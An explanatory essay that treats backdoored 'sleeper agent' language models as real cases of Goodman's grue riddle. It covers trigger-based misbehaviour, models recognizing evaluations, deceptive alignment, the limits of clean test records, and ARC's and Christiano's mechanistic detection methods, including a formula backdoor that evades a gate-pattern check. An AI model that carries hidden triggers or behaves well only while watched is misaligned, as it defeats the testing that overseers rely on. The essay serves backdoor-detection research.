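# Backdoored and Sleeper-Agent Models as Real Cases of Goodman's Grue

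## Goodman's grue and models with hidden triggers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a disposition to behave differently only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or date. Researchers call a language model a "sleeper agent" if it generally behaves well but misbehaves on a cue, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2024. People have built such models on purpose, and anyone who tests one without the cue sees nothing wrong.

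In 1946, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem, which he later called the new riddle of induction. He showed that the same observations can fit two rules equally well even though the rules disagree about unobserved cases. His example used an invented color word, "grue". The riddle is about projection, or extending a finding from examined cases to unexamined ones. Safety testing is also projection, since a developer tries thousands of prompts and draws a conclusion about the ones customers will send.

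If an examiner cannot distinguish a safe model from a backdoored one by its outputs, the model's internal mechanisms might reveal the difference. The examiner could group inputs by the mechanism that processes them and check whether the triggered inputs form a separate group. Whether this works depends on whether a trigger needs its own mechanism or can use the ones that process other inputs.

### Green and grue

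Pick some future time T. Goodman's word then has this definition:

*x* is grue if someone examines *x* before T and *x* is green, or if nobody examines *x* before T and *x* is blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the riddle with a gemologist whose notebook records only green emeralds, all examined before T. Every one of those stones is also grue, because it meets the first half of the definition. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But for an emerald first examined after T, the first generalization predicts green and the second predicts grue, which for that stone means blue.

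In Goodman's original version, a grue emerald that a miner digs up after T was blue all along and never changed color. In many retellings, grass or gems turn from green to blue on a certain day. The riddle still works that way, but the original fits software better, because a fixed model has a fixed response (or a fixed spread of responses) to each input, no matter when someone tries it.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the book of his 1953 London lectures, Goodman (1983) took it as plain that past greenness confirms future greenness and that past grueness confirms nothing. It is harder to explain why. He pointed out to his audience that every word they had heard so far had come before the final sentence of the lecture, and he hoped this did not lead them to expect that every later word would too. Past regularities are easy to find, so a theory of prediction needs a way to tell which ones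 support predictions about new cases. Predicates that support such predictions are called "projectible". Philosophers have proposed several tests for projectibility, beginning with Goodman's own, which relies on the words people have habitually used in making predictions.

Some of Goodman's terms for classifying hypotheses also apply to testing models. A hypothesis is supported when it has positive cases, violated when it has negative ones, and exhausted when no undetermined cases remain. After a clean test run, "this model never writes unsafe code" is supported and unviolated. It will stay unexhausted for as long as anyone uses the model, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. But "this model never writes unsafe code until it sees the trigger" is also supported, unviolated and unexhausted after the same test run.

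### The backdoor as a grue-like rule

Let f be an ordinary model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and let t be a trigger. The backdoored version f\* is then

f\*(x) = f(x) if x does not contain t,
f\*(x) = g(x) if x contains t,

where g is whatever the person who planted the backdoor wanted. This is close to the definition that the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, uses in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, though ARC asks only that the two functions behave similarly on ordinary inputs. Inputs take the place of emeralds here, and outputs take the place of colors. A folder of test transcripts with no trigger in them is the gemologist's notebook.

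In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander compared grue to models with hidden triggers and credited the comparison to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In a May 2023 talk, Aaronson (2023), *Reform AI Alignment*, listed grue as a much simpler relative of "deceptive alignment", the worry that an AI system might behave well in training so as to be free to behave otherwise later. He noted that even grue was beyond the learning theory of the 1980s. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) had already argued that researchers puzzling over what image classifiers learn were facing questions akin to Goodman's.

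Alexander was responding to experiments in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built sleeper agents and found that ordinary safety training left the bad behavior in place. He first gave a reason to be unimpressed. The training contained no triggers, and the models were already safe without triggers, so there was nothing to correct. But he also pointed out that training normally generalizes very well. A model that learns on a Wednesday, in lowercase English, not to endorse racist statements will also decline on a Thursday, in Spanish, or in capitals. Someone might reasonably have hoped that a thousand lessons in writing safe code "in 2023" would carry over to 2024.

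Alexander answered that hope with an argument from the blogger Nostalgebraist that a model can hold a general rule together with an exception. Suppose a developer trains a model to be racist toward Italians and nobody else, then adds more anti-racist lessons that never mention Italians. The order of the lessons should matter little, and the later ones don't cover the exception. Alexander compared this to grue. A person who started out believing that grass is green until 2030 and blue afterwards could collect photographs and spectrophotometer readings through the end of 2029 without finding a reason to change their mind.

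In this use of grue, the learner is the model and the thin evidence is its training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the riddle in the same way and coins the word "saferous", which means safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. E can be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once the model is in use. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has therefore also trained it on saferous ones, with the same data.

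A person testing a finished model faces the corresponding problem from the outside. *Institutional AI* (2026) observes that once models can recognize an evaluation, high scores are consistent with both a well-behaved model and a deceptive one. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson noted that any reputable company's model will have said before release that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with a biological weapon. It may say so because it will go on acting that way, or because it has recognized a test. The same arithmetic applies to training and testing, and it is easiest to follow from the tester's side.

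### What a clean test record is worth

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of a test on the choice between f and f\*:

odds after = odds before × P(results | model is f) / P(results | model is f\*).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If no test input contains t, each possible output has the same probability under f as under f\*, so the ratio is 1. An examiner who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of f is still at 99 to 1 after ten million tests. This holds even though language models sample their words partly at random, because the two models do so with identical probabilities.

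Testing is still useful because it can detect other kinds of bad behavior. Suppose the examiner starts out 90% confident that the model is safe, and assigns 1% to a backdoor and 9% to the possibility that the model misbehaves on one ordinary prompt in a hundred. A model that misbehaves that often would pass 10,000 tests with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a clean run rules it out. Confidence in safety rises to 98.9%. The probability of a backdoor also rises, from 1% to 1.1%, because a backdoored model would also pass every test.

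Statisticians can also describe a clean record by putting an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn test input produces a failure. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

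That figure applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A model could fail whenever the trigger appears and still be consistent with the figure, if triggered prompts are rare enough among those inputs. If the trigger is the year 2024 and every test prompt is set in 2023, the failure rate in use can go from zero to 100% on January 1, 2024, even if the statistician made no mistake. If an attacker knows the trigger, the relevant failure rate is the one for prompts the attacker writes.

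A tester who tries random strings has almost no chance of finding a nine-token trigger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, gives the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models in 2022 as about 100,000 tokens. There are therefore 100,000⁹, or 10⁴⁵, strings of nine tokens, and a random one matches a given nine-token trigger with probability 10⁻⁴⁵. The table shows how quickly the search becomes impractical as the trigger gets longer.

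| Length of trigger | Chance that one random string of that length matches | Random strings needed for a 95% chance of a match | Time at a million strings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | under a second |
| 2 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | about 95 years |
| 9 tokens | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | about 10³² years |

Longer prompts help a little. A thousand random tokens contain 992 stretches of nine, which raises the chance that a prompt includes the trigger to roughly 10⁻⁴². But testers don't have to search at random. One of the Hubinger team's triggers was the ordinary word "deployment", which a tester working through a list of suspicious words might well try. The nine-token figure applies to a trigger chosen to be unguessable. No formula gives the chance of finding a guessable one, because that depends on how good the tester's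 guesses are.

The ratio of exactly 1 is also an idealization. Planting a backdoor can slightly change a model's ordinary behavior, so ARC lets f and f\* differ on a small fraction ε of normal inputs. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including an input on which the two differ. Even then, the tester would need to know f's output on that input, and usually has no clean copy of f to run.

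### Where the comparison is loose

Goodman's riddle does no practical harm, largely because nobody seriously believes that all emeralds are grue. People start with overwhelming odds against the grue rule, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged. Backdoored models do exist, so the starting odds against a hidden trigger are an open question. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency pressures a laboratory to produce a coding model that inserts vulnerabilities only for users at a certain military's internet addresses. It also describes a more ordinary route, in which an attacker plants text on a site such as Wikipedia and waits for a developer to train on it. Some backdoors might be desirable. Aaronson has proposed a hidden shutdown command, such as "ROSEBUD456", that only the humans in charge would know.

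In response to critics of the experiments, Hubinger argued that if later training cannot remove deception once it is there, reassurance can come only from arguments that deception was unlikely to arise in the first place. Ordinary training may never produce a deceptive model, but anyone unsure of the arguments for that has little else to rely on.

The boundary between the two rules also differs in kind. Whether an emerald is grue depends on when somebody examines it, so before T a gemologist cannot examine any of the stones on the other side of the boundary. A backdoor's trigger is a feature of the input, so a tester in 2023 can type "the current year is 2024" into a prompt and see what happens. For most backdoors, the deciding evidence is therefore available today to anyone who knows which inputs to try, which puts the tester in a much better position than the gemologist, at least in principle.

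The advantage shrinks for triggers that a tester cannot produce. ARC describes earlier work in which the trigger depends on a digital signature, so only the holder of a secret key can make an input that activates it. A model might also respond to real evidence that testing is over, such as news of events that happened after the tests. The condition for misbehaving is then very close to "nobody is examining this", which makes the comparison with grue almost exact.

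Alexander's claim that no evidence could overturn a belief in grue is also too strong. A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that it holds only for direct evidence. The believer got the idea from somewhere, and evidence against the source counts against the idea. If the same line of thought led someone to expect that trees would turn blue after 2023 and grass after 2024, then green trees in 2024 are a reason to expect green grass in 2025. For a model, indirect evidence would include records of who trained it and on what data, or the discovery of a backdoor in another model from the same supplier. None of this evidence comes from testing the model's outputs, so the ratio of 1 doesn't apply to it.

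### Terms for looking inside a model

The most direct evidence of that kind comes from the model itself, since two models that give the same outputs on every test can still compute them differently. ARC formalized backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. If the attacker may choose the trigger freely, the defender can in general do no better than chance, because the attacker can find two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ. The defender therefore needs some further difference between f and f\* to tell them apart. For a deceptive model, ARC expects that difference to lie in the model's internal reasoning, though it finds such reasoning hard to define formally.

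An examiner can look for that difference in advance or at run time. In an advance check, the examiner inspects the model without having a triggered input. In a run-time check, the examiner inspects the model's internals while it processes a given input, and only has to determine whether something unusual is happening. The run-time check gives the examiner more information, since any trigger would be in the input.

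Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, so a trigger at the start of a prompt can affect a word at the end only if some heads carry information about it forward.

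A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. It multiplies each number in a vector of activations by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

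Activation patching tests whether a particular internal activation can cause the bad behavior. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and saves one activation, then runs it on a matching prompt without the trigger and swaps in the saved activation. If the bad behavior appears, that activation was enough to cause it in that setting.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each stands for something a person can recognize, such as a language or a date.

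Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on how rare positives are. If one input in a million carries a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered input it catches.

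## Sorting inputs by the mechanism that handles them

An examiner who groups inputs by mechanism is proposing an answer to Goodman's riddle, which is that test results for some inputs support predictions about untested inputs handled by the same mechanism. It may not be enough that the inputs look alike or that the model answered them well. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a grouping projectible, and Scorzato (2025) reports in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no answer has won wide acceptance. The leading answers are still worth comparing because they have different consequences for a backdoored model.

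### Green is as artificial as grue

The quickest complaint about "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Perhaps only words that people can define without naming a particular time or place deserve a role in predictions. Goodman replied with a companion word, "bleen":

*x* is bleen if someone examines *x* before T and *x* is blue, or if nobody examines *x* before T and *x* is green.

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would need a definition of "green", and it would go like this:

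*x* is green if someone examines *x* before T and *x* is grue, or if nobody examines *x* before T and *x* is bleen.

For speakers who take "grue" and "bleen" as basic, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the form of a definition cannot separate projectible words from the others, because the two languages are exactly symmetrical. Scorzato describes a more general version, in which someone packs all the assumptions of a theory, however contrived, into a single new symbol Ξ and writes the whole theory as Ξ = 0. He proposes checking whether anyone can measure Ξ directly, with an ordinary error bar. For contrived symbols, they usually cannot.

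The trick also works on backdoors. The backdoored model f\* looks like the ordinary model f with an exception for the trigger t. But let h be the function that gives the attacker's output g(x) when t is absent and the ordinary output f(x) when t is present. Then

f(x) = f\*(x) if x does not contain t,
f(x) = h(x) if x contains t,

and now the ordinary model is the one with the exception. If f and f\* are only functions, nothing in the way people write them down shows which one is suspicious. A model is also a particular network with particular weights, though, and either some part of that network responds to t or no part does. Emeralds are similar in this respect. Their color comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and nothing in the crystal responds to the date on which somebody looks at it.

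### What makes a grouping projectible

Goodman's own answer relied on habit. A predicate is "entrenched" if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, in predictions. When two hypotheses have the same record but disagree about new cases, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and if every conflicting hypothesis is overridden.

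Testers have long projected "writes safe code", and hardly anyone has projected "writes safe code until the prompt says 2024", so entrenchment favors the prediction of safety. But it favors that prediction equally for backdoored and clean models, because it depends on which predicates testers have projected before and not on the model. Entrenchment may accurately describe how people evaluate software, but it gives the wrong prediction whenever the model has a backdoor.

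W. V. Quine answered in 1969 that projectible predicates pick out natural kinds, which are groups of similar things. People have an inborn sense of similarity, and natural selection explains why it often works, since noticing what green things have in common helped our ancestors. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, quotes Quine's remark that color is "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Quine expected science to improve on the inborn sense, with each mature science using its own measure of similarity. Chemists would compare molecules, and biologists would compare ancestry or genes.

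Our inborn sense of similarity is a poor guide to how language models behave. Two prompts that differ only in the year look almost identical to a person, yet a sleeper agent may respond to them in opposite ways. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner finds the same mismatch in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network fail badly, often an image altered in ways people can't see. In a well-known case, adding a faint pattern of pixels to an image changed a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

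Buckner cites 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues as evidence against researchers' first suspicion, that such errors came from noise in the training images. Networks trained only on adversarial images went on to classify new, natural images well. When the researchers removed the fragile, invisible features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. These features therefore carry real information about what is in a picture. Buckner concludes that a predicate might be projectible even if no human would find it natural. He also warns that some of these features may be artifacts of the networks, like lens flare in a photograph, which can also help with prediction. Nobody has to plant an adversarial example, so it isn't a backdoor, but it gives testers the same reason to worry. A network may be sorting inputs by features that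 they would never think to vary.

Richard Boyd holds that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because an underlying causal mechanism keeps them together. Khalidi takes kinds to be the categories that scientists discover and revise, and he borrows an example from John Stuart Mill. Linnaeus classified plants by counting their stamens and pistils, which was easy to do but allowed few predictions, because plants with the same count had little else in common. "Coding questions" may be a similar class for a language model. If one internal process produces the answers to many prompts, good answers to some of them are a reason to expect good answers to the rest, but that reason doesn't extend to prompts where the trigger makes a different process take over.

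In 1975, Frank Jackson proposed a condition on the evidence and put no restriction on the predicate. Suppose that every lobster you have seen was cooked and red. You know that they would not have been red uncooked, so you shouldn't conclude that live lobsters are red. More generally, suppose that all the examined cases have some extra property H. You shouldn't extend a finding to cases without H if you know that the examined cases would have turned out differently without it. For emeralds, H is having been examined before T. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it before T, but it would not have been grue.

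Applying this to a backdoor requires choosing the right H. If H is "somebody ran this prompt as a test", the backdoored model passes, because a fixed model would have given the same response outside the test. The relevant H is "does not contain t". Adding t to a prompt that got a safe answer would leave the answer safe with f but not with f\*. But a tester who doesn't know t has far too many candidates for H to check, because every prompt in the test set lacks almost every possible string.

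Critics have objected that a believer in grue can use Jackson's method too, by holding that the emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it, and therefore still grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* replies that this is a disagreement about the physical world, and that everything known about optics and chemistry counts against the grue-believer's view. Christopher Dorst has raised a subtler version of the objection, in which the grue-believer accepts all the physical facts but disagrees about which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one. The reply is that this person no longer means what other people mean by "would". If they make predictions on that basis, with T set at 2020, they will expect the next emerald to be blue and then see that it is green.

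These replies work because people have a well-tested theory of emeralds. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a given language model would have responded if a prompt had been different in some unknown way. Suspecting a hidden trigger requires no bizarre assumptions about physics, and the suspicion may well be right. Jackson's condition is therefore the right one to apply to a backdoored model, but determining whether it holds requires something else.

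### The mechanism criterion

Evidence about how the model works might supply it. The argument for sorting inputs by mechanism goes like this:

1. Test results support a prediction about a new input only if something connects the model's behavior on the tests with its behavior on that input.
2. In a finished model, the connection is a mechanism that produces the behavior in both cases.
3. So a test result extends to a new input only if the same mechanism handles both.
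4. In a backdoored model, triggered inputs go through a mechanism that clean inputs do not use.
5. So results on clean inputs do not extend to triggered ones, and an examiner who can identify the mechanisms can see where the results stop applying.

Line 3 is the mechanism criterion. The weak point in the argument for it is premise 2, because training can also connect two mechanisms. A model might refuse racist requests in English and in Spanish through partly separate mechanisms that both work because the same training shaped them. Someone who knew this could reasonably extend the English results to Spanish, but they would be relying on the model's training history, which is in doubt when somebody may have planted a backdoor. Premise 2 is better read as a claim about what the tests can show without that history.

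The criterion is also only a necessary condition for a correct projection. An 8-bit adder, which can represent whole numbers only up to 255, correctly adds 100 and 100, but if it drops the overflow, it outputs 44 for 200 plus 100. The same circuit handles both sums, so the criterion allows the incorrect projection from the first to the second. A trigger that works through shared machinery could make a projection fail in the same way.

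Premise 4 is a factual claim, and it could be true of some backdoors and false of others.

### Christiano's normal reasons

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, proposed a practical version of the criterion in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed internally. His example is a model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. It predicts the same picture of a diamond whether the diamond will stay where it is or a thief will swap in a convincing fake. Anyone relying on the model needs to know which of these outcomes the prediction is based on.

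Christiano would start from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. Researchers would look for an explanation, which he calls π, of why the network's weights lead it to predict that the diamond will appear in those cases. When a new input leads to the same prediction, they would check whether π still explains it. Roughly, π might be that the cameras keep receiving light from one stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond between two video frames, the arrangement is not stable, and the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so π does not apply.

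Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that look unusual, whereas Christiano's method would flag inputs that the model processes unusually, even if they look normal. That would help against a trigger consisting of one common word.

A real network may have many normal reasons for a single behavior, and a few bad reasons may explain some of the original cases. ARC allows for this by setting a small limit, ε, on the share of cases that bad reasons might explain. Suppose three separate reasons account for 90%, 9% and 1% of the cases, and ε is 2%. The 1% reason might be bad, because the other two account for 99% of the cases, so a new input that depends on it raises an alarm. An input that depends on the 9% reason doesn't, because that reason is too common to be bad.

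The method can fail even on familiar inputs. If a billion equally common reasons produce the behavior and ε is one in a billion, any single reason fits within the allowance, so any ordinary input might raise an alarm. The method also needs limits on what counts as a reason. Christiano wants reasons to be like the terms of a sum, which an examiner keeps or drops whole. If the examiner could accept and reject individual cases, they could draw a boundary around any cases they liked, which would make the method useless for much the same reason that "grue" is.

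False alarms are a bigger problem when a model does something new and good. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in the original cases, and the model later predicts that the diamond will stay safe because a clever new defense will stop a robber. The reason is new, so the alarm may go off just as it would for a fake. Christiano suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond to help with this. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that one fact explains both the camera's picture and the plate's reading, which it couldn't do if a thief had tampered with both sensors. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is. False alarms matter less if a person can review each flagged input, and this kind of review may be enough for detecting backdoors.

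Christiano recommended backdoors as a test of the whole approach, because researchers can easily build models with two mechanisms and check whether a method separates them. Others have since run such tests on question-answering models that make mistakes for one particular user.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

The proposal would fail if two mechanisms could differ without anyone being able to tell them apart in a reasonable amount of time. Christiano looks for such cases in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and the hardest one he found comes from number theory.

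The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime by picking a random whole number a smaller than n and dividing aⁿ by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number soon fails when the test is repeated. But a few numbers that are not prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons. A number n passes for every base a if no prime divides it twice and if, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560. The test gives the same result in both cases, so someone who used it to define "prime" could count 561 as prime.

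One better test looks at intermediate steps. With a = 2, dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares did this would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. Christiano saw no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically, and mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a good replacement. He worried that training might likewise produce a network whose outputs depend on two different mechanisms before anyone has a method for separating them.

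ARC hoped that people can always distinguish sufficiently different mechanisms efficiently. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering with sensors. He had no clear counterexample, since good primality tests exist. But he gave that limited weight, because it is hard to search for counterexamples when nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" exactly. If the claim is false, better tools for reading networks won't solve the problem alone. Somebody could understand every step of a computation and still have no practical way to tell which mechanism handles a given input. Researchers have since replaced guesses like this with proofs for backdoors in some simple kinds of program.

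### Grain

Whether two inputs share a mechanism depends partly on how finely the examiner describes it. Christiano imagines a deceptive model that predicts videos accurately during training because it has concluded that its survival depends on this, and that later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network, including its knowledge of the world, are active both times. Christiano hopes that the mechanisms still differ. During training, the answers vary with what the model believes, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, they vary with its strategy. An examiner who only listed the active parts would miss this difference.

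Suppose a toy network's residual stream contains just two numbers at each position, and one attention head adds (3, 0) on a clean prompt and (3, 2) on a triggered prompt. An examiner who sorts by component groups the two prompts together because the same head is active in both, while one who sorts by direction separates them because the head adds to the second number only on the triggered prompt.

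Suppose the head adds (3, 0) on both prompts, but a later layer passes this signal on for one prompt and cancels it for the other. The head and direction are the same for both, so only a description of the whole causal path separates the prompts. Sorting by the features of a sparse autoencoder gives yet another grouping, which depends on which dictionary the autoencoder learned.

At the coarsest level of description, the mechanism is the whole network. Every input goes through it, so the mechanism criterion never blocks a projection. The finest description lists every activation exactly, so hardly any two prompts share a mechanism and the criterion blocks nearly every projection. At an intermediate level, an examiner who already knows which inputs are triggered can usually find a description that separates them from the others, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. With enough freedom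 in choosing the description, the examiner could equally well define a grue-like "mechanism" that consists of one head on clean prompts and another head on triggered ones, so that all the prompts share it.

One safeguard is to decide how finely to sort inputs before seeing any triggered ones. Another comes from Mill, who thought that members of a real kind should share important properties beyond those that follow from its definition. If prompts that activate a direction also respond alike to edits and fail in similar ways, then activation of that direction predicts other properties of the prompts. Examiners may also have to change their categories as they learn more. Khalidi points out that biologists first grouped vertebrates by their spinal columns and later by common descent, so the group now includes some animals without vertebrae.

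### One input or every input

A run-time check can show which mechanism handles a new input, but only for that input and only when the model is already in use. ARC suggests operators could respond to an alarm by shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case. This may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be a disaster, or if nobody can judge what the right output would have been.

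A developer who says before release that a model has no backdoor is making a claim about every future input. That claim needs an advance check, because a run-time check covers only the input it is run on. ARC expected finding a backdoor in a model "at rest" to be far harder than recognizing an attack in progress.

An advance check can also run into Goodman's riddle. Suppose an examiner records a model's activations on 10,000 clean prompts and finds the same mechanism every time. The record fits "this mechanism handles all inputs" and "this mechanism handles all inputs until t appears" equally well. If the machinery for the trigger is inactive on clean prompts, another million recordings of them won't help. The examiner has to work out from the weights what the model would do on inputs nobody has tried, but all the weights are available before the trigger appears.

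Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that projectibility belongs to a bounded inference from particular observations to particular new cases under particular conditions, not to a benchmark or an AI system in general. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant text. Its score fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions from supplied text". These descriptions support different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. Testing the model on more questions of the original type won't show which description to project.

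Reynolds names four common sources of support for a projection: testing the target cases directly, deliberately varying features that might matter, knowing from other work which differences matter, and repeating the study under new conditions. A tester without the trigger can't test triggered inputs directly, and varying features helps only if one of the variations happens to include the trigger. Knowledge of the model's mechanism would be support of the third kind.

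Reynolds also warns that combining two well-supported inferences doesn't always produce another well-supported inference. Suppose one team shows that mechanism M gives safe answers, and another shows that M handles every prompt a product will receive. Together, these results support the conclusion that the product is safe only if both teams studied the same mechanism. If the first team identified M by its attention heads and the second by features from a sparse autoencoder, they may have used the same name for different things. Both teams could then be right about what they studied, and the product could still have a backdoor.

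## A decision tree and a Boolean formula with backdoors

In a small enough program, an examiner can follow every step and prove whether a trigger needs its own mechanism. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied several kinds of program this way in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, using a precise version of ARC's detection game. In a decision tree, a rare trigger almost always has to take an unusually long path, so a defender can catch it by counting steps. In a Boolean formula, every step a trigger takes can be a common one, depending on how the formula is written.

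### The detection game

The programs in the game take a string of n bits and output one bit. The trigger here is a complete input, written x\*, and not a phrase that could turn up in many inputs. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f. The function must come from an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.
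2. Someone draws the trigger x\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, and the chance that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to work out which.

The defender sees the whole program and can run it on other inputs, but has no clean copy for comparison. A defender who guesses wins half the time. Since the defender is given one particular input, this is a run-time check.

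It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, they could let f output 1 only on x\*, and let f\* output 1 only on some other random string. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender would get a function with one random special string, plus a random input that is almost certainly not that string. The defender could not tell the two cases apart and could only guess.

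In that example, the attacker has removed an exception instead of adding one. The real game avoids this because the attacker has to commit to f before anyone draws x\*.

### Why a rare exception needs a deep leaf

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test reads one bit of the input, and the path goes left for 0 or right for 1 until it ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits tested on the path to it. A leaf is a natural candidate for a mechanism, since all inputs that reach it gave the same results on the same tests.

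Suppose all strings of bits are equally likely. A leaf at depth d then receives a fraction 1/2^d of the inputs. A tree with s leaves has at most s of them at depth d or deeper, so a random input reaches one of them with probability at most s/2^d. For s = 1,000 and d = 30, this bound is 1,000/1,073,741,824, or slightly less than one in a million.

A trigger is likely to get that deep if the backdoor is rare enough. Suppose that on x\*, the original tree reads a bits and the backdoored tree reads b bits. Any input that matches x\* on all of those bits reaches the same two leaves as x\*, so the trees disagree on that input too. Such inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total, and the trees may disagree on no more than ε of the total. Therefore

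1/2^(a+b) ≤ ε, which means that a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

For example, if the inputs are 64 bits long and the trees disagree only on x\*, then ε is 1/2⁶⁴ and the two depths add up to at least 64. Because x\* is random, the original tree has less than a one-in-a-million chance of handling it deeper than depth 29. If it handles x\* at depth 29 or less, the backdoored tree must handle it at depth 35 or more. A defender who raises the alarm at depth 30 or more will therefore miss fewer than one trigger in a million and raise a false alarm on fewer than one clean input in a million.

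More common backdoors require a lower depth threshold. If the defender accepts an error rate of δ, Christiano and colleagues prove that the check works whenever ε is below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and a 1% error rate, the defender raises the alarm at depth 17, and the check works for any backdoor that affects fewer than one input in ten billion.

The check takes very little computation, because the defender evaluates the tree once, on the given input, and counts the bits the tree reads. Christiano and colleagues call a defense "mechanistic" if it uses the way a program computes its answer, as this one does.

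The defender should worry when a supposedly random input lands on a deep leaf. The leaf's depth alone is not suspicious, since an honest tree that outputs 1 only when the first 40 bits are all 1 has a leaf at depth 40. To check the tree in advance, an examiner could instead list all 1,000 leaves and read off the output at each. Inputs that share a leaf share an output, so this list would determine the tree's output on all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which makes the tree better suited to the mechanism criterion than most programs.

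The argument also depends on the bits being independent. If the first 30 bits were always copies of one another, half of the inputs could reach a leaf that comes after tests of all 30, and the depth check would constantly raise false alarms. Words in a prompt are far from independent, so depth would be a poor measure of rarity for prompts. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even without independent bits.

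### A backdoor made of common steps

A Boolean formula combines bits with AND and OR gates. The obvious counterpart of the depth check is to look at the pattern of inputs that each gate receives and ask how often a random input would produce that pattern. Thomas Read found a formula that gets past this check. In its four-bit version, the original and backdoored functions are

f = x₄x₃
f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

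where x₄x₃ means "x₄ AND x₃" and ∨ means OR. The brackets multiply out as in school algebra:

f\* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The middle term drops out because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever that term is 1. So f\* outputs 1 whenever f does, and also whenever the first three bits are all 1. The two functions differ only on the input 1110, where f outputs 0 and f\* outputs 1.

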